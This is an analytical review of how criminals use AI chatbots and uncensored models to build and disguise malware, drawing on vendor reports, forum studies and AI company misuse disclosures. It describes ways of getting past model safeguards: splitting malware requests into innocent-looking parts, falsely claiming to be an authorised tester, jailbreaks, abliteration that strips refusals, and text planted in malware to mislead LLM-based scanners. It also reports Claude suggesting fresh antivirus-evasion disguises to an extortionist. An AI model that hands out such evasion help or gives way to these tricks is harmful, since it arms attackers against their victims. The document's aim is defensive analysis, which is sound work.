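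Using these services may already have made some buyers easier to identify. In February 2026, a BreachForums user published what he said was the complete customer database of wormgpt.ai, one of several public websites that use the WormGPT name. SOCRadar reports that the database covered more than 19,000 users and included email addresses, payment data and subscription records. SOCRadar doesn't say that it authenticated the data, and some users may have signed up out of curiosity, with no criminal intentions.

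Dependence on a provider also limits what a seller can offer. Xanthorox has a setting for internet access, but when Sancho and colleagues tried it, they got only an error message. They suggest that browsing criminal websites through Google's systems would attract Google's attention, so the seller's need to hide may have made the product worse. Fear of being noticed might also explain why he bans customers from creating phishing sites, although his terms cite the law.

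### What the testers received

Sancho and colleagues asked Xanthorox to write two programs that could help malicious code evade detection. The first was to run concealed malicious code, with features meant to attract less notice from security software. The second was to obfuscate code, which means rewriting it to make it harder for people and scanners to interpret. The researchers judged the results readable, well explained and effective.

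"Effective" here seems to mean that the code did what they had asked. They don't report running it against an antivirus product, so their test doesn't show whether it would have evaded one. They say that ordinary commercial chatbots refuse such requests, but don't describe trying the same requests on one. Tools that obfuscate JavaScript, the language in their second task, have been freely available for years, partly because legitimate companies use them to protect their websites' code. A $300 subscription might save a buyer time and give him a tool better suited to his needs, but it wouldn't give him an ability he couldn't get elsewhere.

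Xanthorox did badly on requests for information. It couldn't search the web or criminal forums, didn't recognise fairly recent software vulnerabilities and had no stolen data. The researchers concluded that it fell short of its advertising. They couldn't test Agentex, a more expensive product that supposedly turns a request into a finished malicious program.

Unit 42 asked WormGPT 4 for a ransom note and a script to encrypt PDF files on a Windows computer. WormGPT 4 produced both, and Unit 42 describes the script as functional. KawaiiGPT took less than five minutes to set up and supplied a phishing email, a script for moving between computers on a network and a script for stealing emails. Unit 42 calls the email-stealing script basic and concedes that the network script offers nothing hugely novel.

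Unit 42 makes several claims about evasion but reports no test of them. It states that WormGPT 4's fluent messages are far more likely to get past email filters. It also calls KawaiiGPT's email-stealing script stealthy because the script uses a standard Python component and so blends in with normal traffic. That might help on a poorly monitored network, but a company can notice an employee's computer sending its whole email archive, whichever component the script uses. WormGPT 4's output also described its ransomware script as "silent", but that wording is part of the character the model plays.

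The article, which Europol cites, concludes that attackers are using these models. Its evidence is mainly the size of their audiences: WormGPT 4's Telegram channel had 571 subscribers, KawaiiGPT's channel had 180 members, and KawaiiGPT's developer reported over 500 registered users. Subscribers may include researchers, journalists and curious people, and Unit 42 doesn't describe any attack using either model.

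SOCRadar got less impressive results from a WormGPT-branded service it bought access to for its 2026 history. Access arrived within about an hour. The chatbot wrote a keylogger, a program that records what someone types, but SOCRadar noted that similar scripts were easy to find online. It also produced a working imitation of Google's login page. The ransomware it wrote hardly worked, though SOCRadar thought it might do as a starting point. SOCRadar does not report testing whether security software would have caught any of this.

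Of these testers, only Lin and colleagues report using detection systems, and their results are from the 2023 generation of services. They submitted malicious code to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus engines. DarkGPT and EscapeGPT produced code that compiled (turned into a working program) and went undetected. WolfGPT wrote phishing emails that got past a spam filter called OOPSpam, and EscapeGPT created a working phishing page that also went undetected. The services cost $5 to $199, less than the $399 that the researchers give as the price of malware from a conventional seller.

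This shows that some criminal models could produce material that evaded some detectors. Newly written malware often passes a scan at first, whoever wrote it, because the antivirus engines have never seen it before, which makes the result less alarming. Security software on a victim's computer can also react to what a program does once it starts, such as encrypting hundreds of files. To measure what the model added, researchers would need to run its code on a computer with security software and compare it with code from a human of similar skill or from a free tool.

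None of these testers mentions asking for advice about operational security, laundering money or getting rid of evidence. They concentrated on malware and phishing, as the sellers' advertisements do. Their tests therefore don't show whether a service gives good advice about staying anonymous or confident advice that would get its customers caught.

### The market in 2026

The market for criminal chatbots has outlasted many of its brands. Ciancaglini and Sancho thought that by the end of 2025 it had begun to settle around a few lasting sellers, most of whom offered jailbroken access to commercial models. In June 2026, Rapid7 still found it volatile and full of hype. Both could be right if a few services have survived while others continue to appear and vanish.

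Rapid7 divides the market into cheap tools for beginners, with memberships starting at a few dozen dollars, and specialised systems that can cost thousands. It considers most of the "GPT" names disposable labels, which sellers change to avoid takedowns or to rebuild credibility after a service fails. The exception is FraudGPT, which it calls a staple of the underground economy that most buyers use to organise fraud rather than write advanced malware. Rapid7 shows a picture of FraudGPT's website but gives no sales figures and doesn't describe buying or testing the tool. Lin and colleagues paid for FraudGPT and received nothing, so Rapid7's claim needs stronger evidence.

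The survey gives more attention to evasion when it discusses BruteForceAI, a tool that uses language models to analyse login forms. Rapid7 describes it as part of a shift from trying huge numbers of passwords to making fewer, better-chosen attempts. Fewer attempts would be harder for a website to notice, but Rapid7 does not report measuring whether the tool achieves this.

Rapid7 also describes criminals buying other people's accounts on commercial AI services, which may conceal them better than a wrapper does. Forum sellers offer stolen logins, and criminals also hijack API keys, the codes that let software use a model and charge the owner for it. The provider then records the use under the victim's name. The offender gets a better model than most criminal services provide, and no wrapper owner reads his questions. The provider can still read them and may see where the connection comes from,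 and the real owner may notice the bill. Rapid7 shows advertisements for such accounts but doesn't estimate how many criminals use them or how long a stolen account typically lasts.

### Uncensored models as a supply

An offender can avoid both seller and provider by downloading an uncensored model. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* tried to count the uncensored models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. Its researchers couldn't install and question all of the roughly 700,000 models there, so they relied on information about which models were made from which others. If a developer says he made a model by training an uncensored one on a dataset of harmful answers, the new model is probably uncensored too.

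They collected 17,104 models, mostly by searching for words such as "uncensored", along with 1,309 datasets used to train them. They drew a graph that linked each model to the models and datasets its developer had made it from. Then they trained a neural network on 1,218 models they had labelled uncensored and 1,218 they had labelled censored. The network classified the other models from their own descriptions and those of their relatives in the graph.

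The classifier identified 11,598 uncensored models. It was right on almost 99 percent of the labelled examples, although the labels came mostly from developers' own descriptions of their models.

The researchers also directly tested 48 models chosen at random, 12 for each of four ways of making an uncensored model, along with the models from which these derived. They sent 55 harmful requests to the resulting 84 uncensored and 22 censored models. The uncensored models answered 69 percent of the requests without a recognisable refusal, compared with 23 percent for the censored ones. For requests about malware, the figures were 89 and 30 percent. Two other language models rated how harmful the answers were, but their ratings wouldn't establish whether any malware ran or escaped detection.

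The 11,598 models are less varied than the total suggests. About three quarters are compressed copies of others, made to run on cheaper computers. The total also includes models whose developers never added safeguards. GPT-J is one, so WormGPT's developer had no safeguards to remove. Another is Mistral-7B-v0.1, which has almost 20 million downloads, the most of any model on the list. Researchers and companies often build their own models from ones like these, so the download figures are very weak evidence of crime.

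Uncensoring a model is fairly easy. In a technique called abliteration, a developer finds the internal pattern that a model produces when it is about to refuse and removes it without further training. In the researchers' sample, abliteration raised the average share of harmful requests answered from about 13 percent to about 68 percent.

The study's evidence linking these models to criminal services is weaker. The researchers looked at 188 web applications that advertised uncensored chat. From network traffic, settings pages and users' discussions, they identified at least one underlying model for 65 of them and found that 52 used uncensored open-weight models. Thirty-seven of the 52 offered erotic role-play, and only ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. The hacking category is broad enough to include WhiteRabbitNeo, which is marketed as a "cybersecurity co-pilot".

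The researchers also searched three criminal forums and found 32 relevant listings out of 16,106. Twenty promoted applications, including WormGPT. In the other twelve, experienced users explained how to build a private substitute for services like WormGPT, sometimes with ready-made scripts. These listings are better evidence of criminal interest than the download counts, but the researchers don't know how many readers followed the instructions or what they did with the result.

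Ciancaglini and Sancho found no established criminal service running a home-grown model on its own equipment in 2025, and thought that none of the uncensored models on Hugging Face was as powerful as the Gemini model behind Xanthorox. A buyer who wanted good code therefore had a reason to accept the risks of a wrapper. SOCRadar was more impressed by local models in April 2026, writing that they offered the same unrestricted help without "any digital footprint whatsoever". That is an overstatement, because traces can remain on the user's computer. But police and researchers are unlikely to learn that someone uses a local model until police seize the computer. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* could count only published models and advertised services.

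## What do criminals tell each other about AI and evasion?

An offender who runs a model privately may still talk about it on an underground forum. Forum users also complain when a tool doesn't work, which sellers' advertisements never do. Hughes and colleagues, who have read more of these conversations than anyone else, found no credible reports of AI making remote-access malware harder to detect, but good evidence that people use it to make bots and mass-produced content look human.

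### How the Cambridge study worked

Their data come from CrimeBB, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of posts from underground and dark-web forums. It covers more than 15 years and includes general hacking forums as well as ones about stolen accounts, video-game cheating, romance scams and manipulating search rankings. Other academics can use the archive under licence, so they can check the results. Many already use it. Pankow, Hutchings and Clayton (2025) reviewed 203 publications for a ten-year history of the Centre and found that 131 explicitly used its data.

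Hughes and colleagues searched the archive for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "LLM" (large language model), and for general ones such as "model" and "prompt". If a single post matched, they kept the whole thread, because replies often make little sense alone. This gave them 808,526 threads. After they removed those that began before November 2022, 97,895 remained, running to 10 December 2025. Many of these have little or nothing to do with AI. The date cutoff also removed any older thread where people later started discussing ChatGPT, though the researchers assumed that forum rules would make people start a new thread for a new subject.

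They then used a topic model, a program that represents each thread's meaning as a list of numbers and groups similar threads into clusters of at least ten. It found 122 topics, and the researchers picked out 11 about AI, which never had more than 100 threads a month. The program leaves out threads that don't fit any cluster. When the researchers checked it on six boards devoted to AI, it left out 43.7 percent of the threads. The monthly counts are therefore better for showing when interest rose or fell than for measuring how much there was.

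The researchers drew three samples. One contained 300 threads chosen at random across forums and dates, and another contained 300 spread across the topics. For the third, they used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to sort all 97,895 threads, and took the 2,603 it marked as being about "vibe coding" (writing software by describing in ordinary language what it should do) or about using AI to hack in the same way. Two researchers read all 3,203 sampled threads and grouped what they found by theme. One of them also read more than 20,000 other discussions and spent about five hours on the forums.

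The model had also given each thread a more specific label. It labeled 106 threads as coming from people who said AI had helped them overcome a barrier, and 244 as coming from people who said it had changed how they worked. When the researchers read the threads, they found that almost all of these labels were wrong, so the threads supplied few of the first-hand accounts that this field badly needs. Roughly 80 percent of the threads were at least relevant to AI coding, so the researchers kept the threads and discarded the specific labels. They had checked the model on 100 threads beforehand, but fewer than five of those had either of the two labels, too few to reveal the problem.

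The threads the model selected would also have been misleading by themselves. They were long, detailed discussions of AI coding, because the researchers had told the model to look for those. The other two samples contained uses of AI that were far more common on the forums but didn't appear in the model's selection.

### Getting malware past security software

A remote-access trojan is malware that lets someone control another person's computer from a distance. It is useful only until security software detects it, so forum users have reason to look for ways to hide it. Hughes and colleagues saw heated discussions about whether language models could help with this, but no credible account of anyone succeeding. In the threads up to December 2025, they also found no serious malware for sale with a language model built in.

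Some users did try to use AI for evasion. In early 2025, one posted a tutorial on using the Chinese model DeepSeek to rework a crypter, a program that encrypts malware to hide it from antivirus software. Windows' built-in antivirus already recognised the original crypter. Another user mocked the tutorial, replying that if people wrote the next generation of malware this way, a security analyst could finish a day's work in an hour. The first user wrote only that the method should work, and the exchange as Hughes and colleagues reproduce it includes no test by either user, so we can't tell from it whether the method worked.

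*Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs*, a 2023 survey of four forums by the security company Sophos, describes a Hack Forums user who said he had made a keylogger with AI and that no antivirus engine on VirusTotal had detected it. He may have been telling the truth, but a clean first scan is common for any new malware. A user of Exploit, a Russian-language forum with a more professional membership, worried that AI-generated code might be easier to detect. Sophos found only a few examples of AI-written malware, almost all in Python and none novel or sophisticated.

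By 2026, some sellers and forum figures were crediting AI with better evasion. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes an April 2026 post in which a forum administrator claimed to have used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, to improve the evasion techniques of a packer, a program that wraps malware to disguise it. Sophos suggests that his position makes his posts more credible, but also shows that this one was almost identical to a post on X from the previous day, which linked to publicly available code, so he may have copied somebody else's announcement. Sophos did not verify what any of the tools it describes can do.

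Hughes and colleagues explain well why AI has helped so little here. Most people on these forums don't write malware. They buy ready-made scripts, or get them free once they have stopped working well, and a language model has to be more useful than those scripts. Users who had tried coding with AI also said that you need to understand code to notice the model's mistakes and ask for the right corrections. A beginner who receives a broken crypter may not know that it is broken. An experienced programmer could probably have written a working one himself. AI would save him time, which may matter if he has to keep changing his malware to stay ahead of antivirus updates, but users in the study reported general improvements to their coding rather than anything specific to malware.

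### Making automated activity look human

Hughes and colleagues found much more adoption of language models among people who run bots, romance scams and websites designed to climb Google's rankings. The models help them vary the wording of their posts and messages, so platforms have less repetition to detect.

The people running these bots had been disguising automation for years before ChatGPT by adjusting the timing of the bots' actions and mixing in activity by real people. They have now added AI to these methods. The researchers consider this good evidence of real adoption, and it is the best-documented use of language models for evasion on the forums.

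Using AI to evade detection still takes a lot of work. In one thread from 2024, someone asked how websites full of AI-written text had survived a recent change to Google's rankings. A user replied that he only had ChatGPT expand paragraphs he had written himself. Google hadn't penalised him yet, but he wasn't sure how safe this was. This may break a platform's rules rather than the law, but fraudsters need to get past similar filters.

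AI sometimes plays only a small part in evading detection. A user who wanted to promote adult content asked how to stop a social media platform from noticing his bots. The advice he received didn't require a language model. It covered his internet connection, the pace of the bots' activity and learning to grow an account by hand first.

Romance scammers have tried letting a model answer victims' messages, but one forum user who had seen this said a victim could expose the model by asking a complicated question. Others use AI to produce more convincing material for fewer targets. Some think customers are now so suspicious of chatbots that a real person can charge more, so automation may be becoming less profitable in part of this market.

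The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, which announces the study's results, states that AI "was used most successfully" to hide patterns that defenders can often detect and to run social media bots. This success is relative, since most other criminal uses went badly. The researchers had forum posts but not platforms' records of which accounts they had caught. They can therefore show that people adopted AI to avoid detection, but not that their accounts lasted longer. They also report that many website owners' income was falling, partly because Google now answers searches with its own AI summaries, and that they responded by producing even more pages.

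### Criminal models, jailbreaks and distrust

Forum users mostly asked for free access to criminal models, speculated about them or complained that the code was unusable. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence of beginners learning from these services or building working tools with them. WormGPT got a lot of press coverage, but it came up in fewer than 25 threads at any one time. Interest in criminal models has declined since early 2024.

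*What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) reached similar results with different data, more than 160 forum conversations from a commercial threat-intelligence platform. According to Hughes and colleagues' summary of that study, users were mainly trying to jailbreak or adapt mainstream AI products and had very little success with custom criminal ones. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* reports that WormGPT accounted for 26 percent of the product mentions in those conversations. That percentage comes from a small number of conversations that were already about AI. In 373,024 posts and comments on the dark-web forum Dread, *All the Pieces Matter!* found only 109 matches for WormGPT and four similar brands, about 0.03 percent.

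Jailbreaks of mainstream models attracted more interest and were at first more successful. After late 2024, users complained that working methods were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. Some switched to jailbreaking models they could run offline. Those jailbreaks keep working because no company can update the model, but the models were slower and generally much worse. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards hold back criminal use on a large scale, even though a determined person can get around them.

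I would expect forum posts to overstate the scarcity somewhat, since AI companies can read them too.

 Anyone with a working jailbreak has a reason to keep it private, because publishing it invites the company to block it.

Some offenders avoid chatbots because they fear being caught through them. In Sophos' 2023 survey, an Exploit user suspected that Microsoft might use the code people generated to improve its antivirus products, and said he would touch ChatGPT only "with heavy gloves". A BreachForums user wondered whether police could see people's questions and who would be the first to be caught because of it. The buyers in Dupont and colleagues' conversations worried that criminal services might also be logging them.

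Other users were less careful. On XSS, another Russian-language forum, someone presented a plan he had developed with ChatGPT for spreading malware. His screenshots showed a folder with his full name, his computer's name and a photograph that appeared to be of his face.

### What changed in 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to 10 July 2026, which brought the total to 175,290 threads. That implies about 77,000 new threads in seven months, compared with fewer than 98,000 in the previous three years. Interest in AI almost certainly grew, but the search words were broad, so the increase may include a lot of unrelated discussion.

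The biggest change was that forum users adopted Claude, Anthropic's model, for coding in large numbers. They used it overwhelmingly to write the ordinary software an illegal business needs, much as a legitimate company would. Beginners complained that they still couldn't get anything useful out of it, and many people who finished a project couldn't make money from it.

The evidence for 2026 is thinner than for the earlier period. Of the 575 threads the researchers read, a language model had selected 548, and they had already found that such a selection exaggerates the importance of AI coding. Their separate count of product names shows mentions of Claude rising quickly in early 2026, so the trend is probably real, but the sample may miss less common uses of AI.

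Three of the new developments concern hiding:

- More people asked for, or offered, the removal of the watermarks that mainstream AI companies add to images. This could help someone pass off a generated photograph as real, although it has more to do with image generators than with language models.
- Discussion of phone farms and residential proxies increased notably. A phone farm is a collection of real mobile phones that one operator controls, and forum users want them because technology companies restrict what a single device can do.
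- On forums that focus on coding, many users claimed that they could recognise AI-generated code by its style and structure. If they are right, using AI could make some malware easier to identify, but the researchers report no test of the claim.

The interest in phone farms fits what Europol found about SIM farms, which also supply something a language model can't. As text becomes easier to vary, platforms have more reason to check the device that sent it, which gives offenders more reason to buy hardware.

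Sophos also found more activity in 2026 than in 2023. In its 2023 survey, two of the four forums had fewer than 100 posts about AI, compared with almost 1,000 about cryptocurrencies over a similar period. By 2026, forums were opening channels devoted to AI, and sellers were offering access to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok through brokered API keys. Since 1 January, Sophos has seen more offers to hire or work with specialists who can use AI for other people. Some of these offers came from accounts already known for recruiting programmers and social engineers.

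Sophos gives no number for these job offers, so we can't tell how large the increase was. The offers suggest that some criminals consider AI worth paying for but can't use it well themselves, which agrees with the complaints Hughes and colleagues read. They don't show that anyone was hired, or that the work was related to avoiding detection.

### Would successful offenders stay silent?

All of this research depends on people talking where researchers can read it. The study by Hughes and colleagues misses closed groups, and they acknowledge that the people who get the most out of AI may have the least reason to post about it. Without VoidLink's exposed server, its developer's use of AI might have stayed unknown too.

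*Assessing Crime Disclosure Patterns in a Large-Scale Cybercrime Forum* (Hoheisel, Junger and colleagues, 2026) examined how openly users of the forum Nulled.io talked about crime in general. A language model sorted the opening posts of about 121,000 threads from a leaked database covering January 2015 to May 2016. It classified 25.6 percent as openly related to crime, 30 percent as harmless and 40.7 percent as "grey", meaning that they weren't clearly illegal but might help someone commit a crime. The rest were unclear.

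About 37.5 percent of the people who started threads disclosed something criminal at least once, while the rest posted only harmless or grey material. People who wrote more grey posts were more likely to have sent private messages, and the link was weaker for openly criminal posts. Hoheisel and colleagues suggest that some users stay vague in public to attract customers without incriminating themselves.

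The model's labels matched those of human researchers on 83 of 100 test posts. These categories are broad and common, so 100 posts are a much better check here than they were for Hughes and colleagues' two very rare labels.

Open talk about crime is common enough that the absence of success stories about AI and malware is some evidence that such successes are rare. But most people who started threads never disclosed a crime, and nobody knows how many were committing one. A malware writer could ask for help with his code in what looks like an ordinary programming question. Hughes and colleagues found that most positive stories about AI coding concerned people's legitimate jobs or hobbies, and a few of those stories may have left out a criminal use. The Nulled.io data also come from a single forum and predate ChatGPT by more than six years, so they can't show how openly people discuss AI today.

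Hughes and colleagues answer the objection about silence by arguing that a real advance would have produced a visible trade in tools and tutorials. They base this on how these communities have treated earlier innovations. AI is fashionable, so a seller who could demonstrate reliable results would gain customers and status. Some offenders may have moved to Telegram or Discord, but the researchers would expect a useful method to spread back to the forums, which are still large markets.

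This argument is strong for malware and other products that someone can package and sell, but weaker where a mainstream AI product already does the job. Hughes and colleagues describe users asking for bots that would browse online marketplaces in a more human way. No market for these bots developed, because legitimate companies' AI agents could already do much of the work and other users recommended those instead. In this case, the lack of a market was partly a sign that the ordinary products were good enough.

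The argument is even weaker for advice. Someone who asks a chatbot how to avoid leaving traces, or how to explain a suspicious payment, has nothing to sell afterwards, because anyone else can ask the same question. If the advice works, they also have no reason to mention it.

Dread offers some evidence about money laundering but little about operational security. *All the Pieces Matter!* found that posts on Dread's laundering board attracted more comments on average than those at any other stage of fraud it studied, so members were willing to talk. Yet it found only five mentions of AI there, the earliest from February 2025. It may have missed some, because its search terms were mostly product names and technical expressions and didn't include "AI" by itself. It also excluded Dread's operational security board because that board attracts users from the whole forum, not only fraudsters, but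 people would be most likely to discuss there whether a chatbot had helped them stay hidden.

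## How have malware writers used AI to get past security software?

Many people have asked AI to make malware undetectable, though forum users often doubt that it can. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and found some use of Claude for evading a victim's defences in 84.4 percent of them.

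Security software recognises malicious code in several ways. The oldest is to compare a file with signatures, patterns from malware analysts have already examined. A file that has changed enough no longer matches, so malware writers rewrite, encrypt or pad their code. Many products also examine a file's general features, such as whether someone has scrambled it, or run it in a sandbox, an isolated system where it can do no harm. Others watch what programs do on the user's computer and stop one that starts reading every saved password. Network tools look for connections to suspicious addresses. The other checks can still catch malware that matches no signature, and once analysts obtain a sample they can write a signature for it.

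About 65 percent of the accounts in Anthropic's data used Claude to disguise files or code, and 55 percent used it to weaken or switch off security tools. Only 6.5 percent used it for the later step of moving between computers inside a victim's network. Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample isn't random. They don't separate criminals from state groups or report how often the disguises worked. Evasion was about equally common among the accounts they scored as most and least risky, so a request for help with it is a poor guide to how dangerous someone is.

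### Asking for harmless-looking pieces

OpenAI's case study *Cyber Operation* (October 2025) describes how a criminal got help with malware from a chatbot that refused to write it. OpenAI banned several ChatGPT accounts that appeared to belong to Russian-speaking criminal groups. It linked the accounts to these groups because the users posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel devoted to them. Its investigators concluded that one Russian-speaking operator managed the accounts, using proxies and short-lived servers.

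The operator was working on a remote-access trojan, programs to steal passwords and cryptocurrency, and ways to hide them all. ChatGPT refused when he asked directly for a keylogger or an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). He got further by asking for components, such as code to run a program in memory, disguise a file, read data saved by a browser, monitor the clipboard or send files to Telegram. OpenAI believes he then assembled the components outside ChatGPT, but it couldn't observe this or check whether the finished malware worked.

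Many of these components have innocent uses. A backup program also collects files and sends them elsewhere, and game companies scramble their code to deter cheats. The harm comes from combining the components, so a model that considers each request separately may have no good reason to refuse. But the operator had to know which components he needed and how to join them, and many of his questions required deep knowledge of Windows. Asking for the components separately therefore helps a competent programmer much more than a beginner.

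Some of the components look less innocent, including code for getting past Windows' security warnings and code that OpenAI thought he probably meant to use to hide malware from antivirus products. OpenAI writes that its models refused requests that were clearly malicious and had no legitimate application. Professional security testers need to write evasive code too, so this standard allows many requests for it.

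OpenAI found no evidence that ChatGPT gave the operator any capability he couldn't have obtained from several public sources. IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI reached the same conclusion about its other cyber cases that autumn, but expected more attackers to use AI for malicious code. As with Europol's workshops, this finding doesn't account for the time a chatbot can save. The operator evidently found ChatGPT worth returning to, since he worked on the same code across several conversations.

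That habit also created a pattern for OpenAI to notice. OpenAI's full report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), puts such requests in a "gray zone" and explains that the company looks at a user's behaviour over time instead of at single exchanges.

An earlier malware developer had tried to keep OpenAI from getting this view of his work. OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (June 2025) describes a Russian speaker who signed up with temporary email addresses and used each account for one conversation about one small improvement to his code before abandoning it and opening another. OpenAI caught him anyway through its large-scale monitoring for cyber abuse, but doesn't explain how it connected the accounts.

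One malware writer hid his malware in a fake copy of a tool that adds a crosshair to video games. The malware stole logins, sent its traffic through proxies and used code designed to avoid signature detection. He also asked ChatGPT how to make Windows' built-in antivirus ignore certain files. Part of the disguise came from an existing packing product, so he didn't depend on ChatGPT for all of it. OpenAI doesn't say whether he was a criminal or worked for a state, though stealing logins from gamers looks more like ordinary crime.

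Some samples had appeared on VirusTotal, so the malware was probably in circulation, but OpenAI saw no sign that it had spread widely. The company that hosted the fake tool took it down. OpenAI thought the developer had used ChatGPT to work faster, and that this had also exposed his work at an early stage. His precautions may well have made him harder to identify, but they didn't hide the project from OpenAI, which could read his questions.

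State-linked groups have made similar requests. OpenAI's October report describes Chinese-language users who asked for simple ways to disguise code and whose targets suited Chinese intelligence needs. They discussed in detail how to encrypt their malware's traffic, but then used a simple fixed key. In a Korean-language group, possibly North Korean, each account kept to one kind of task, which may have been a precaution or just how the group divided its work.

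### Criminals who relied on Claude

The operators in OpenAI's cases already knew a good deal about Windows, but Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a ransomware seller in the UK who apparently did not. He had advertised on Dread and two other criminal forums since at least January 2025. His ransomware cost $400, or $800 with a control panel for managing victims. He also sold a crypter for $1,200, advertised as "FUD", or "fully undetectable". Its price, three times that of the basic ransomware, suggests that he expected customers to value hiding malware from security software more than the ransomware itself.

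Anthropic concluded that he seemed to need Claude to write the encryption, the evasion features and the parts that depended on the inner workings of Windows. People often ask for help with work they could do themselves, so a chat log may exaggerate how much he depended on Claude. Even so, the case is better evidence of a weak programmer producing sophisticated malware than anything Hughes and colleagues found on the forums.

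Anthropic examined the ransomware and called it capable. It also wrote that sellers like this one were distributing tools that "can bypass" the products companies use to watch for suspicious behaviour on their computers. But it described the ransomware's evasion features without reporting a test against any security product, so it is unclear whether the ransomware was undetectable. It also gave no number of buyers or victims. Anthropic banned the seller's account and introduced new ways to detect people uploading, modifying or generating malware.

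The same report describes a Russian-speaking developer who understood Windows well but relied heavily on Claude to write his malware. Within two hours of Claude generating it, samples appeared on VirusTotal from Russia, the UK and Ukraine. Anthropic took this as a possible sign that he was already using it against people. Malware writers also upload their own work there to see which antivirus engines catch it, so some of the samples may have been tests.

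An extortionist in the report certainly used his tools on real targets, running Claude Code during break-ins that may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. He demanded money to keep their data private, in some cases $500,000 or more. He told Claude that he was an authorised security tester. Claude produced disguised versions of a tool for carrying hidden network traffic, to keep Windows' antivirus from recognising them. When the first attempts at evasion failed, it suggested other disguises, including making malicious programs look like Microsoft's own.

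The attacker could report a failure and get another idea within minutes, which is more useful than a single piece of code. Anthropic doesn't say which version got past the antivirus, if any did. The attacker stole a lot of data, but he also had stolen passwords and had searched thousands of remote-access systems for weak ones, so the disguises may have contributed little to his success.

### Malware that queries a model

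Malware can contact a language model by itself after it reaches a victim's computer. If it receives newly written code each time, each copy can look different, so a signature for one may not match the next.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published in November, describes the first such malware that Google had found. PROMPTFLUX, which Google discovered in June 2025, came closest to the idea of constant disguise. Its author designed it to send its code to Google's Gemini and save a rewritten version that antivirus software might not recognise. One variant was supposed to do this every hour. But the author had disabled the function that replaced the code, and Google judged that the malware couldn't yet compromise a computer. Nobody has identified the author, but the file names resembled the bait that profit-seeking criminals use.

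Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of February 2026 describes a later program, HONESTCUE. It requested code from Gemini to download and start a second piece of malware, then ran that code in memory, so that stage left no file for a scanner to examine. Its requests looked like ordinary programming questions. The criminal OpenAI described also split a malicious task into harmless-looking pieces, but in this case a program sent the requests.

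Google thought HONESTCUE was probably a trial by one person or a small group with limited skills. All the samples on VirusTotal came from a single submitter, who seemed to be making small changes to the malware and checking it against antivirus engines. Google's reports differ on how HONESTCUE works. In the May 2026 report, Google wrote that it queries Gemini for ways to disguise its own code, almost word for word what Google had written earlier about PROMPTFLUX.

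The table covers the malware in Google's reports that uses a model while running.

| Malware | Who was behind it | Status in Google's reports | What the model was for |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Unknown, with signs of a profit motive | Experimental | Rewriting the malware to avoid antivirus software |
| HONESTCUE | Unknown, probably one person or a small group | Probably a proof of concept | Writing code to fetch and start more malware, partly to avoid detection |
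| PROMPTLOCK | Not stated | Experimental | Writing scripts to find, steal and encrypt files |
| PROMPTSTEAL | APT28, a Russian state group | Used against Ukraine | Writing commands to collect documents and system information |
| QUIETVAULT | Not stated | Used in operations | Searching a victim's computer for more passwords and keys |
| PROMPTSPY | Not stated | Not stated | Operating the screen of an infected Android phone |

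PROMPTFLUX and HONESTCUE are the two malware programs that used a language model mainly to avoid detection, and neither had got beyond testing. The malware that attackers had definitely deployed against victims used language models for other purposes.

The technique has drawbacks that may explain this. The malware needs an internet connection and access to a model, and the provider can cut that access off, as Google did with PROMPTFLUX. A program that contacts an AI service for no obvious reason may look suspicious on a company's network. The malware's author also can't check the new code before it runs. If one rewrite in twenty contains a serious mistake, malware that rewrites itself every hour will probably break within a day. Older malware could already change its appearance using fixed rules, without any of these problems.

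Google's November report also lists FRUITSHELL, malware containing text meant to mislead security products that use language models to examine code. Google has seen attackers use it, but doesn't report how often the text misleads those products.

### Traces that AI leaves in code

Attackers can get much of the same benefit by having a model write the disguising code in advance. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of May 2026 describes two programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, that Russia-linked attackers used against Ukrainian organisations. Both contained large amounts of irrelevant code, apparently written by a language model, to make them look harmless. LONGSTREAM checked the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times. CANFAIL still had comments in its code marking certain sections as unused.

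COINBAIT, a phishing kit that Google found in November 2025, imitated a cryptocurrency exchange. Google linked some of its use to a known criminal group and thought an AI website builder had probably sped up its construction. The code was full of chatty status messages that all began the same way, so analysts could reliably recognise it. The kit's best protection against filters came from loading images from the AI company's own website, which security tools were more likely to trust, and from the group's use of a large commercial network to hide its servers' addresses.

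Google's analysts could only count the AI-written code they recognised. A malware author who deletes the comments and renames the messages leaves much less evidence, so careless authors are probably overrepresented in the known cases. These examples are therefore weaker support than they seem for the forum users who claimed they could recognise AI-written code.

### What criminals did in 2026

The newest criminal cases involve less effort to hide malware than the 2025 ones. Guru and colleagues saw a small shift in this direction among accounts banned by Anthropic. In the second half of the year they studied, people used Claude less to write standalone malware or disguise code, and more for work inside a victim's systems.

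Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its largest criminal case concerns suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. They mostly broke into systems with stolen passwords and access tokens. One of them, a French speaker, used ten rented cloud servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for credentials developers had left in them by mistake.

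An intruder who signs in with an employee's stolen login and copies a database through the company's normal software may never install a malicious file for an antivirus program to find. The company would have to notice unusual activity on the employee's account. Criminals used stolen logins long before language models, but the affiliates could now have Claude work out an unfamiliar system and write the scripts to copy its data. One affiliate extracted login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

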